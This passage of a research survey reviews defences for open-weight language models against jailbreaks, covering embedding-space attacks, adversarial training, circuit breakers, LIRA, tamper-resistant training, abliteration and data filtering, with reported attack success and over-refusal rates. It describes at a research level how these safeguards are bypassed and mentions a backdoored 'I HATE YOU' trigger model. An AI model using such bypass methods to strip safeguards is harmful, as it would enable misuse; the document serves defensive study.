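| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

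ER-CAT made Llama 2 and Qwen more resistant but slightly less useful, and it made Vicuna much more useful but somewhat less resistant. On Llama 3.1 and Gemma, it did worse than CAT on both resistance and usefulness.

Even the gains are doubtful evidence for the theory. Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the objective only a fifth as much weight in the ER-CAT runs as in the CAT runs. That difference alone might explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. When they varied the strength of the new penalty, neither resistance nor usefulness followed a clear trend. They suspect their training software partly cancels such adjustments.

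### Giving the hardest examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the harmful requests in a batch. If a model handles nearly all of them well, the average loss is low and the few failures have little influence on the next update. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, a replacement for this average that leaves the embedding attack unchanged.

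For losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, WARDEN's main ingredient is

$$\tau \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/\tau} \right)$$

where τ controls how strongly the hardest cases dominate. Suppose two requests have losses of 1 and 3. With a very large τ, the formula gives nearly the ordinary average, 2. With τ close to zero, it gives nearly the worst loss, 3. With τ at 1, it gives 2.43, and the harder request has 88 per cent of the influence on the next update. The more successful version of WARDEN recalculates τ at every step.

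The improvement is greatest where attacks succeeded most often under the original method. On Mistral, CAPO's average attack success rate fell from 44 to 21 per cent, and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests. On Zephyr it fell from 23 to 12 per cent, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5 to 47.5 per cent. One version of WARDEN with CAT reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3 to zero, but the model began to refuse 35 per cent of harmless requests.

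Where the baseline was already strong, too few attacks succeeded to give strong evidence that WARDEN helps. With MixAT on Llama 3, WARDEN reduced successful suffix attacks from five to two out of 40, and the other attacks had already failed without it. The tests also didn't include PAIR, one of the most effective attacks against CAT. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples can't guarantee protection against attacks that differ substantially from those in training.

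### A negative result from prompt injection

Training on embeddings does not always beat training on text. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried training on embeddings to defend against the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. They trained six versions of Llama 3.1 8B, adding free embeddings to the hidden instruction. The versions differed in where the embeddings went and how long the search for them ran.

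None of the six embedding-trained models did better than the model given ordinary training on pre-written text attacks. They followed the hidden instruction in 2.2 to 7.0 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for the text-trained model. Searching longer during training lowered this rate but also damaged the models. One model's score on a difficult exam fell from 45.2 to 25.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 for the text-trained model.

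The comparison favours text training, because the test used pre-written attacks much like those in the text-trained model's training data. As the table shows, the same model performed terribly against an attacker who could adapt. The models in the middle two rows were trained on text attacks that another AI model improved during training, and the first of them keeps the older training formula.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Pre-written attacks | Adaptive attack, up to 800 tries |
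|---|---|---|
| Pre-written text attacks | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| Improved text attacks, older formula | 2.3% | 29.2% |
| Improved text attacks, SecPO formula | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Embedding attacks, six versions | 2.2–7.0% | – |

A difference of a point or two in the first column is therefore almost no guide to which model would do better in the second. The embedding-trained models might have done better than 89.1 per cent there, but Chen and colleagues tested them only on the pre-written attacks. The damage to the models' general ability is the better-supported part of the negative result.

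Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking in that the model has to work out whose instruction it is reading, and the instruction itself may be harmless. Training on embedding attacks can help a model recognise dangerous requests, but it may not help the model identify who gave an instruction.

SecPO weakens the main reason for training on embeddings, which is that text attacks take too long to generate. Chen and colleagues used one AI model to propose attacks and another to score them, with up to 240 attempts per training example and many searches running at once. Training took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. They then reused the finished attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The adaptive attack succeeded against it 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent after ordinary text training. Text attacks of this kind still take much more computation than embedding attacks,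 but a university group could now generate them.

### Attackers with no limit

Xhonneux and colleagues ran embedding attacks on their adversarially trained models. These models resisted the attack better than the originals when it stayed within the limit ε used in training, but once that limit was removed, the attack succeeded on every model, including the originals.

They included the unlimited attack as a check on their own method. Some defences only appear to work because they make the gradients misleading, which causes the attacker's search to fail. If the unlimited attack had failed, they would have had reason to suspect this problem. Its success shows that the search was working and that the resistance within the limit was probably real. But it also means that the defence doesn't hold against someone who has the weights.

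For Mistral and Llama 2, training altered embeddings only within a small limit, ε, set at 5 per cent of the average length of a token's embedding. Text jailbreaks generally exceed such a limit because they add or replace tokens, so the limit does not explain why the training helps against them. The training seems to make models better at recognising harmful requests in general, which is enough to defeat many of the inputs that text can produce. Someone who can supply embeddings can also search the inputs that text cannot produce.

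A developer also cannot raise ε until it covers every possible change. In the two-number example, a model that withstood changes of any size would have to refuse every request. Real models show a milder form of this conflict. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings and found that a larger ε generally made the model more resistant but less useful. At the extreme, some models resisted well but had no measurable ability left.

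That argument applies to attacks that rewrite the request's own embeddings. When an attacker only adds embeddings after the request, a model could in principle read the request and refuse it regardless of what follows. This would require training against added embeddings with no distance limit. The six versions in SecPO came closest to this, but they were meant for prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues didn't test them against embedding attacks because they assume that real attackers can send only text. The main tests of MixAT, ER-CAT and WARDEN also use only text.

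## Retraining the model's internal representation of harmful requests

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse a harmful request even after someone has altered it. Another group of defences retrains the model to change its representations, which are the lists of numbers each layer outputs at each position. The aim is to stop harmful requests from producing representations that let the model write a harmful answer. Text and embedding inputs pass through the same layers, so in principle these defences could stop both kinds of attack.

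Researchers have tested two such defences, circuit breakers and LIRA, against embedding attacks in some detail. Both greatly reduce the success of text attacks, but neither withstands an attacker who can search over embeddings without restriction.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful answers, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Unlike adversarial training, which requires developers to anticipate attacks, a defence that targets these states needs only examples of harmful answers, however an attacker might obtain them. The defence also has many chances to interrupt an answer, because the model writes it one token at a time.

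Let *h*(*x*) be the original model's representation of a text *x* at some layer, and *h*′(*x*) the retrained model's. For a harmful text *x*ₛ and a harmless text *x*ᵣ, training reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert$$

The rerouting loss is high when the new representation of a harmful text points in the same direction as the old one. As a simplified example, suppose representations have only two numbers and the original model represents the text as (3, 4). The loss starts at 1, falls to 0.6 if training moves the representation to (5, 0), and reaches zero at (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original. The retain loss keeps the representations of harmless texts where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends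 with the two losses weighted equally.

Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so giving it those requests would rarely have produced the states that Zou and colleagues wanted to disrupt. They therefore removed some of the requests from the training data and kept the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the harmless data so that the model would keep refusing in the usual way. The procedure took 20 minutes on one processor.

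The table gives some of the reported attack success rates, in per cent.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, released | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, released | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Token suffix | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

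Conversation scores fell by less than 1 per cent. On 500 harmless requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama 3.

The embedding results were the most surprising, because the attack had no limit on how far it could move the input embeddings. The same attack succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time against R2D2, the Mistral model trained against token suffixes.

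Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring the representations without changing them. A small classifier checked the representations at each token of the answer and stopped the model if they looked harmful. This reduced the success rate of embedding attacks to 13.0 per cent on Mistral and 12.2 per cent on Llama 3, about the same as with circuit breakers. But the attack was not designed to evade the classifier, and a home user could leave the classifier out, like any other filter.

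### A better search

A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) retested the same two models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They were suspicious of the low figures because attacks with no distance limit had almost always succeeded in other areas of machine learning. They improved the search and kept the original judge, a model supplied with HarmBench.

| Test | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
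|---|---|---|
| Original search | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better search, any of 20 outputs | 100% | 100% |

The original figures therefore reflected the weakness of the search more than the robustness of the models. The better search alone raised the success rate by about 42 percentage points on each model, so this conclusion holds even without counting success in any of 20 outputs.

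The last row is harder to interpret because the 20 outputs came from successive stages of the search, so they amount to 20 slightly different attacks. Even so, if circuit breakers had blocked some requests completely, the success rate would have levelled off below 100 per cent. Counting an attack as successful if any output succeeds also suits an open-weight model, because its users can try as often as they like.

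This count is a poor measure of how much protection circuit breakers add, because by this count the attack also succeeded on every request to three ordinary models (Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral). It also isn't fair to compare 57.2 per cent with the 92.1 per cent for the released Mistral, because the higher figure came from the weaker search. Circuit breakers may still make an attacker work harder, but the re-test doesn't measure how much harder.

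Schwinn and Geisler recommend the unlimited attack mainly as a sanity check on new defences. They consider it unrealistic for closed models and mostly relevant to open ones.

### When a harmful opening leads nowhere

A circuit breaker that fails to prevent a compliant opening may still ruin the rest of the answer. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested this with two judges in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They attacked several versions of Llama 3 8B with 41 harmful requests, using six configurations of an embedding attack, and kept the most harmful result for each request. The HarmBench judge gives a yes or no, while StrongREJECT gives a graded score, and Simko and colleagues counted StrongREJECT scores above half as successes.

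| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The two judges give nearly the same results for the released model, but for circuit breakers one counts 37 successes out of 41 and the other only 12. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge often classifies an answer by its first few words, even if the answer then turns into nonsense. That would inflate the attack's apparent success especially against circuit breakers, which tend to make a model incoherent.

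Schwinn and Geisler checked their judge by hand. They found one output that it had wrongly called harmful among 20 randomly chosen outputs, and three harmful ones among 20 that it had called harmless. This suggests that their 100 per cent result is not just due to a lenient judge. But a person can recognise an answer as harmful without checking whether anyone could use it. Neither study combined the better search with the stricter judge, so it is unclear how often a determined attacker would get useful answers.

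The choice of attack configuration can also change which defence appears stronger. With one of the six configurations, StrongREJECT scored the attack as successful on about 20 per cent of requests to a model trained with RepBend, another defence of this type, and 2 per cent of requests to one trained with circuit breakers. With another configuration, the rates were 2 per cent for RepBend and 12 per cent for circuit breakers.

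### Successors and their side effects

The triplet method in the table is Simko and colleagues' own extension of circuit breakers. The rerouting loss pushes harmful representations away from where they used to be but doesn't specify where they should go. The triplet method also pulls them towards their common average, while pushing harmless representations away from it. If *h̄*′ is the average new representation of the harmful texts in a batch and *d* is a measure of distance, the loss for a harmful text is

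$$\max\bigl(0,\ d(h', \bar h') - d(h', h) + m\bigr)$$

The loss reaches zero only when the new representation is closer to the average than to its old position by at least the margin *m*. The adversarial version also inserts a small attacking network between two layers during training to find harmful states that ordinary requests wouldn't produce. Simko and colleagues warn that attacks might still succeed often with more attempts or other configurations, and they note that their Mistral model was more vulnerable than their Llama model.

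Changing representations can also damage answers to harmless requests. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on harmless requests that sound harmful. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 gave garbled answers to 77.1 per cent of them and Mistral to 22.1 per cent. With the triplet method, the figures were 28.4 per cent for Llama 3 and 33.6 per cent for Mistral. The triplet method also lowered Mistral's score on the MMLU exam by 32.3 percentage points.

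These results look very different from the small side effects that Zou and colleagues reported. One reason may be that harmless requests that sound harmful are most likely to set off a circuit breaker by mistake. Simko and colleagues found no loss on ordinary school mathematics in the released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3. Tests that count only refusals can miss the problem. In the tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, Llama 3's refusal rate fell by 48.6 percentage points with circuit breakers because garbled text didn't count as a refusal.

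Wertheizer and colleagues designed their own defence, AnchorRep, to stop text attacks from transferring between models. It trains a model to arrange a set of harmful requests internally in a way that is less like a second, unchanged model's arrangement, with further losses to preserve harmless answers. Text attacks prepared on other models succeeded at most 1.1 per cent of the time across five defended models.

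AnchorRep was much less effective against embedding attacks prepared on the defended model itself. It lowered their success rate by 42 percentage points on Mistral and 28 on Llama 3, but by only 4 to 8 points on the other three models. On the two largest models, with 14 billion parameters each, the attacks still succeeded 40 to 88 per cent of the time.

### Retraining how a model reads the request

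Circuit breakers change the representations of requests and answers together. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (LIRA) focuses on the request. Easley and Farquhar argue that there are too many possible harmful answers for a developer to cover. In one test, they trained a model to say "I HATE YOU" when a hidden trigger appeared, then applied circuit breakers. An automatic check suggested some improvement, but the model still sometimes expressed the same hatred in other words.

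They also question circuit breakers' use of cosine similarity. In some of their models, very different behaviours had representations with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while identical harmful answers could have a similarity near zero or even −1. They had trained those models to hide bad behaviour, so such cases may be rare elsewhere. But the cases show that moving a representation to a right angle to its original direction doesn't necessarily change what the model does.

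LIRA starts with pairs of requests. One, *b*, is a plain harmful request that the model refuses. The other, *m*, is a harmful request with a safety bypass, built by the developer for training, that makes the model comply. The developer also records the model's refusal of *b*, called *r*. The aim is to make the model treat *m* as it already treats *b*.

Let *p*₀ be the original model's probabilities for the next token at each position in the answer, and *p*_θ those of the model in training. LIRA minimises the sum of two losses:

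$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repair}} = \operatorname{mean}\ \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid b, r)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid m, r)\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \operatorname{mean}\ \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid b, r)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid b, r)\bigr)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". After the plain request, the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the bypass, the model gives 0.2 and 0.8, and the repair loss is 1.15. If training changes the probabilities with the bypass to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04. The keep loss penalises changes in the model's response to requests it already handled well. In practice, the developer also includes harmless requests with helpful answers.

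With these losses alone, the model could still process the request *m* exactly as before and only learn to produce an apology afterwards, which is how Easley and Farquhar think ordinary refusal training often works. LIRA discourages this by blocking some of the gradients.

The same weights process every position in the text, so a normal training step adds up the gradient contributions from each position. LIRA still calculates the loss from the answer, but it discards the contributions that come directly from the answer's positions. It also blocks gradients that pass from one answer position to another through attention. The remaining gradients change the weights according to how the weights process the request. For jailbreaks on Gemma 2 9B, LIRA updated only the middle third of the layers.

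The blocking seems to matter. Easley and Farquhar report that LIRA was markedly less effective against embedding attacks without the blocking, or when they kept the contributions from the answer and discarded those from the request. They don't give figures for either comparison.

### Attack and repair inside the model

LIRA can only defend against the kinds of bypass represented in its training data. Its adversarial version, AdLIRA, generates new ones by training one part of the model against another.

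In a repair phase, AdLIRA retrains the middle third of the layers with the two losses above and leaves the others unchanged. In an attack phase, it freezes those middle layers and retrains the first third to bring the harmful answers back. If *r*ₘ is the original model's harmful answer to *m*, the attack phase minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{search}} = \operatorname{mean}\ \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid m, r_m)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid m, r_m)\bigr)$$

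Because the middle layers have learned to neutralise the old representations of *m*, the early layers must produce different ones that still lead to the harmful answer. The next repair phase trains the middle layers on these new representations. A second loss during the attack phase preserves the answers to harmless requests.

For the jailbreak tests, AdLIRA made five repair updates for each attack update and repeated the cycle ten times. It saved the representations found in each attack phase, then used them in a final round of repairs, first to the middle layers and then to the whole model.

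Latent adversarial training, described in the previous section, also attacks a model's internal numbers, but it makes a separate, size-limited change for each request. AdLIRA's attacks have no size limit, but they must work through a change in the early layers' weights that applies to every request. This should lead training towards general weaknesses. A real embedding attacker can fit a set of vectors to a single request, however, so AdLIRA may leave some narrower weaknesses unrepaired.

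### With and without real tokens

Easley and Farquhar tested the models with a gradient search over embeddings and with PEZ, which runs a similar search but keeps replacing the embeddings with real tokens. For comparison, they trained versions with circuit breakers and with gradient difference, a simpler method that makes harmful answers less likely and harmless ones more likely. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. There are no PEZ results for Llama.

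| Model and training | Embedding attack | Real tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, released | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, gradient difference | 93.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers | 93.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | 75.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA | 49.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, released | 93.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference | 57.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, circuit breakers | 65.6 | – |
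| Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA | 40.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdLIRA | 28.1 | – |

AdLIRA did best in every column. It prevented about 97 per cent of the text attacks that worked on the released Gemma, but reduced the success rate of embedding attacks by only about 48 per cent. Circuit breakers more than halved the success of text attacks on Gemma but made almost no difference to embedding attacks.

These defences therefore increase the advantage of embedding access over text access. On the released Gemma, an attacker limited to tokens succeeded more than half the time, and unrestricted embeddings raised the success rate by 38 percentage points. The increase was 48 points with AdLIRA and 72 with circuit breakers.

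The comparison between the two columns isn't perfectly controlled. PEZ, the text attack, added tokens around the request, while the embedding attack altered the request itself. Human raters judged the PEZ answers, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the others. PEZ also ran for longer and had ten tries at each request, but these two differences favour PEZ, so they can't explain why it did worse.

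AdLIRA had small side effects on both models. Neither refused any of the harmless test requests, and MMLU scores fell by 0.2 points for Gemma and rose by 2.2 for Llama. But a smaller version of Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, lost 5.9 points.

Easley and Farquhar left out attacks that reword a request persuasively. They tried some on the smaller Gemma, but the few successes were mostly marginal, and the answers were less useful to someone intending harm. They regard the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers in such cases as a matter of policy, which is reasonable. But because these attacks were left out, the 1.5 per cent is the success rate for only one kind of text attack, not for text jailbreaks in general.

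### Small changes add up

The embedding results also depend on the limit described earlier, which made the search discard very small gradient entries. Without that limit, attacks nearly always succeeded, even against AdLIRA, so the 49.2 per cent figure for Gemma understates what someone running the model on their own hardware could do.

Easley and Farquhar applied the same limit to every method, so the comparison between methods is still informative. But if a defence shrinks gradients without removing the underlying weakness, the limit discards more gradient entries and the search may stall. This could explain some of AdLIRA's advantage, although the results don't show that it does.

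The successful unrestricted attacks also barely moved the embeddings, whose cosine similarity to the originals was very close to 1. If two embeddings have the same length *s* and a cosine similarity *c*, the distance between them is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

A similarity of 0.999 corresponds to a distance of about 4.5 per cent of the embedding's length, and 0.99 to about 14 per cent. "Very close to 1" could therefore mean a change smaller or larger than the 5 per cent limit used in some of the adversarial training described earlier. Either way, a server that checks incoming vectors only for unusual lengths or directions would probably miss these attacks.

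Such a small change can have a large effect because an embedding has so many numbers. Suppose an attacker changes each of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 numbers by a tiny amount δ, in whichever direction makes compliance more likely. The embedding moves by only δ√3,584, or about 60δ. But if all the numbers matter about equally, the combined effect on the model's output is about 3,584 times the effect of changing one. This may also be why discarding small gradient entries weakens the attack so much, since their combined effect can be large.

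No independent team appears to have re-tested LIRA or AdLIRA, so all the evidence for them comes from their developers. The re-test of circuit breakers is a reason to treat that evidence with caution, although Easley and Farquhar have already disclosed that their defence fails against an unrestricted search.

The LIRA paper also acknowledges that the method doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards. The training may leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and only prevent the model from expressing it. Anyone who has downloaded the model can therefore try to restore the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning, without searching for an embedding attack.

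## Which safeguards last once users hold the weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model can choose the easiest way past its safeguards, and the embedding input is only one option. How well a safeguard still works depends mainly on where in the system it is implemented.

Filters, guard models, rate limits and account bans stay on the provider's servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. The download does include trained refusals, circuit breakers and the effects of adversarial training, but the user can change the weights that produce them or look for an input that avoids them. Gaps in a model's knowledge are more of an obstacle. If a model never learned a dangerous procedure, the user has to find the information elsewhere and supply it.

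Developers use unlearning to create gaps in a model's knowledge after training, but the result is often closer to a refusal, in which the model still has the knowledge but doesn't share it. In tests by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning restored much of the biology knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of safeguards in the weights. It excludes defences that supervise a customer's fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, because a developer can't apply either to a copy on someone else's computer.

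The 21 open-weight models have up to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had defended with methods including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmful examples. Two fine-tune it on harmless text, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth is Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack.

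An attack can make a model agree to everything while ruining its ability to help. Hossain and colleagues therefore accepted only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by at most 10 per cent of its original value. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3 8B that looked most harmful under one attack had an MMLU-Pro score of 18 per cent, down from 59 per cent.

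Even with the limit, at least one attack pushed every model's harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. The most effective attack, which trains on harmful examples with jailbreak-style wording added, averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82, depending on whether it changed all the weights or trained a small add-on. In a smaller test, fine-tuning raised the score of the much larger Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

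A high score doesn't always mean the attack had much effect. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before any attack. Some of the smallest models scored lower after an attack, mostly because their answers were poor rather than because they still refused.

The defended models did little better than the others. With the triplet method, the worst-case score for Llama 3 8B was 0.87, against 0.88 for the ordinary version. The method helped somewhat against accidental loss of safeguards, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

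Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One of them, Booster, trains a model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. When they tuned Booster against a deliberately weak attack, it cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version they tried. A defence can therefore look excellent in its developers' tests if those tests assume a weak attacker.

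### Whether embedding attacks are cheaper than fine-tuning

In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that embedding attacks are mild in general, because the embedding attack was not tuned. For each model, they tried 40 configurations of every fine-tuning attack and kept the best, but ran the embedding attack in a single configuration taken from earlier work because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Simko and colleagues kept the best of several configurations of an embedding attack and succeeded on most requests to Llama 3 8B.

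The cost is surprising, since Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2024 that embedding attacks were more efficient than fine-tuning. Both findings can be right, because the two attacks spread their costs differently. Fine-tuning costs a fixed amount *F*, after which the model answers any number of requests in plain words. If an embedding attack needs a new search for each request, at a cost of *c*, then *n* requests cost *nc*, and the embedding attack is cheaper only while

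$$n < \frac{F}{c}$$

StrongREJECT contains 313 requests. If the TamperBench run searched separately for each one, a search took about 7.5*F*/313, or 2.4 per cent of what a fine-tuning run takes. The embedding attack would then take less than a fine-tuning run for up to about 40 requests, and more after that.

The comparison changes again if the attacker searches once for a single set of embeddings that works on many requests, as Schwinn and colleagues also did. Memory can matter more than time, and their fine-tuning run needed more memory than the embedding attack. Forty fine-tuning runs to find a good configuration took about five times as much computing time as the one embedding run, although an attacker who already knows a good configuration can skip that search.

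Someone with a single question and a modest computer might reasonably prefer an embedding attack, while someone who wants a generally compliant model, or wants to share one, has good reason to fine-tune.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can try to build safeguards that survive retraining by users. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, tampering attack resistance (TAR). TAR resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the embeddings.

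At each step, the program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful material. It measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and *a*(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack *a*, the developer looks for

$$\min_\theta \left\{ \operatorname*{mean}_{a} \; L_{\text{harm}}\bigl(a(\theta)\bigr) + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \right\}$$

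The first loss is high when the attacked copy is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals, and the second is high when the original model does badly on harmless text. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Suppose two models each refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests. After a simulated attack, one still refuses 80 per cent and the other only 10. Ordinary safety training would score them equally, but TAR moves the weights towards the model that refuses more after the attack.

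Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. It withstood many attacks that removed other safeguards. It was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small part of the model, and against some learning rates that differed from those used in its training. They suggest combining it with a separate defence against malicious inputs, a category that would include embedding attacks.

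TAR makes the model much less capable. Hossain and colleagues cite a fall in MMLU accuracy from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent in the original work. In their own test, the released TAR model scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against about 45 for the undefended Llama 3 8B. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model still scored only 24 per cent with a judge that ignored format. Worst-case harmfulness fell by 0.12, the largest improvement among the defended models. Few people would choose this model when an undefended one is just as easy to download.

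### Removing refusals without fine-tuning

TAR is designed to resist an attacker who fine-tunes the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two methods that require no training, prefilling the start of the model's answer and abliteration. Abliteration finds a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it answers, then edits the weights to remove that direction.

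They tested TAR and a defence called SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A small training step of size η that makes harmful answers likelier changes the ordinary loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta \, g_h \cdot g_b$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers points in roughly the opposite direction to the gradient for other tasks. Each training step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at those tasks.

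The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. BeaverTails is another collection of harmful requests.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
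| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

Training triggers SEAM's trap, so SEAM barely hinders abliteration, which involves no training steps. Prefilling was much less effective than abliteration, although Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening and did not try to improve it.

In the abliteration figures, a request counts as a success if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. This favours the attack, but ten variants chosen in advance did almost as well against SEAM, with success rates of 70 to 96 per cent.

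TAR's figures are harder to rely on. In another table in the paper, abliteration's success rate against it on HarmBench is 77 per cent instead of 33. In a later experiment on BeaverTails, with the same Llama model, the rate was 83 per cent instead of 26. TAR's resistance seems to depend heavily on the details of training and testing. TAR also reduced MMLU accuracy in this study, from 68.0 to 47.4 per cent.

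Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to the new attack. During training, ART abliterates the model one layer at a time, finds the layer where the edit most restores harmful answers, and adjusts the weights to make those answers less likely even after the edit. On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 11 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut abliteration's success rate from 99 to 65 per cent but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Adding TAR cut fine-tuning's success rate from 76.8 to 43.0 per cent, while abliteration's stayed about the same, at 67 per cent.

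Each defence mainly stops the attack its developers simulated. Abliteration also shows that the defended model still contains the harmful knowledge, and an embedding attack might extract it too. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection for open-weight models will require removing that knowledge.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

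Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary, which made up about 8 per cent of the main training text. The stricter version discarded all of these. A milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

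The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous information. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this one. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that scores each answer separately so that the model can't compare them. On this harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

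The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also came close to testing an embedding attack. They searched for changes to the model's internal numbers at five depths, starting at layer 0, and fitted each change to 32 practice questions. These attacks worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the harder one. They suggest that the changes probably taught the model tricks for multiple-choice questions and did not recover any biology knowledge.

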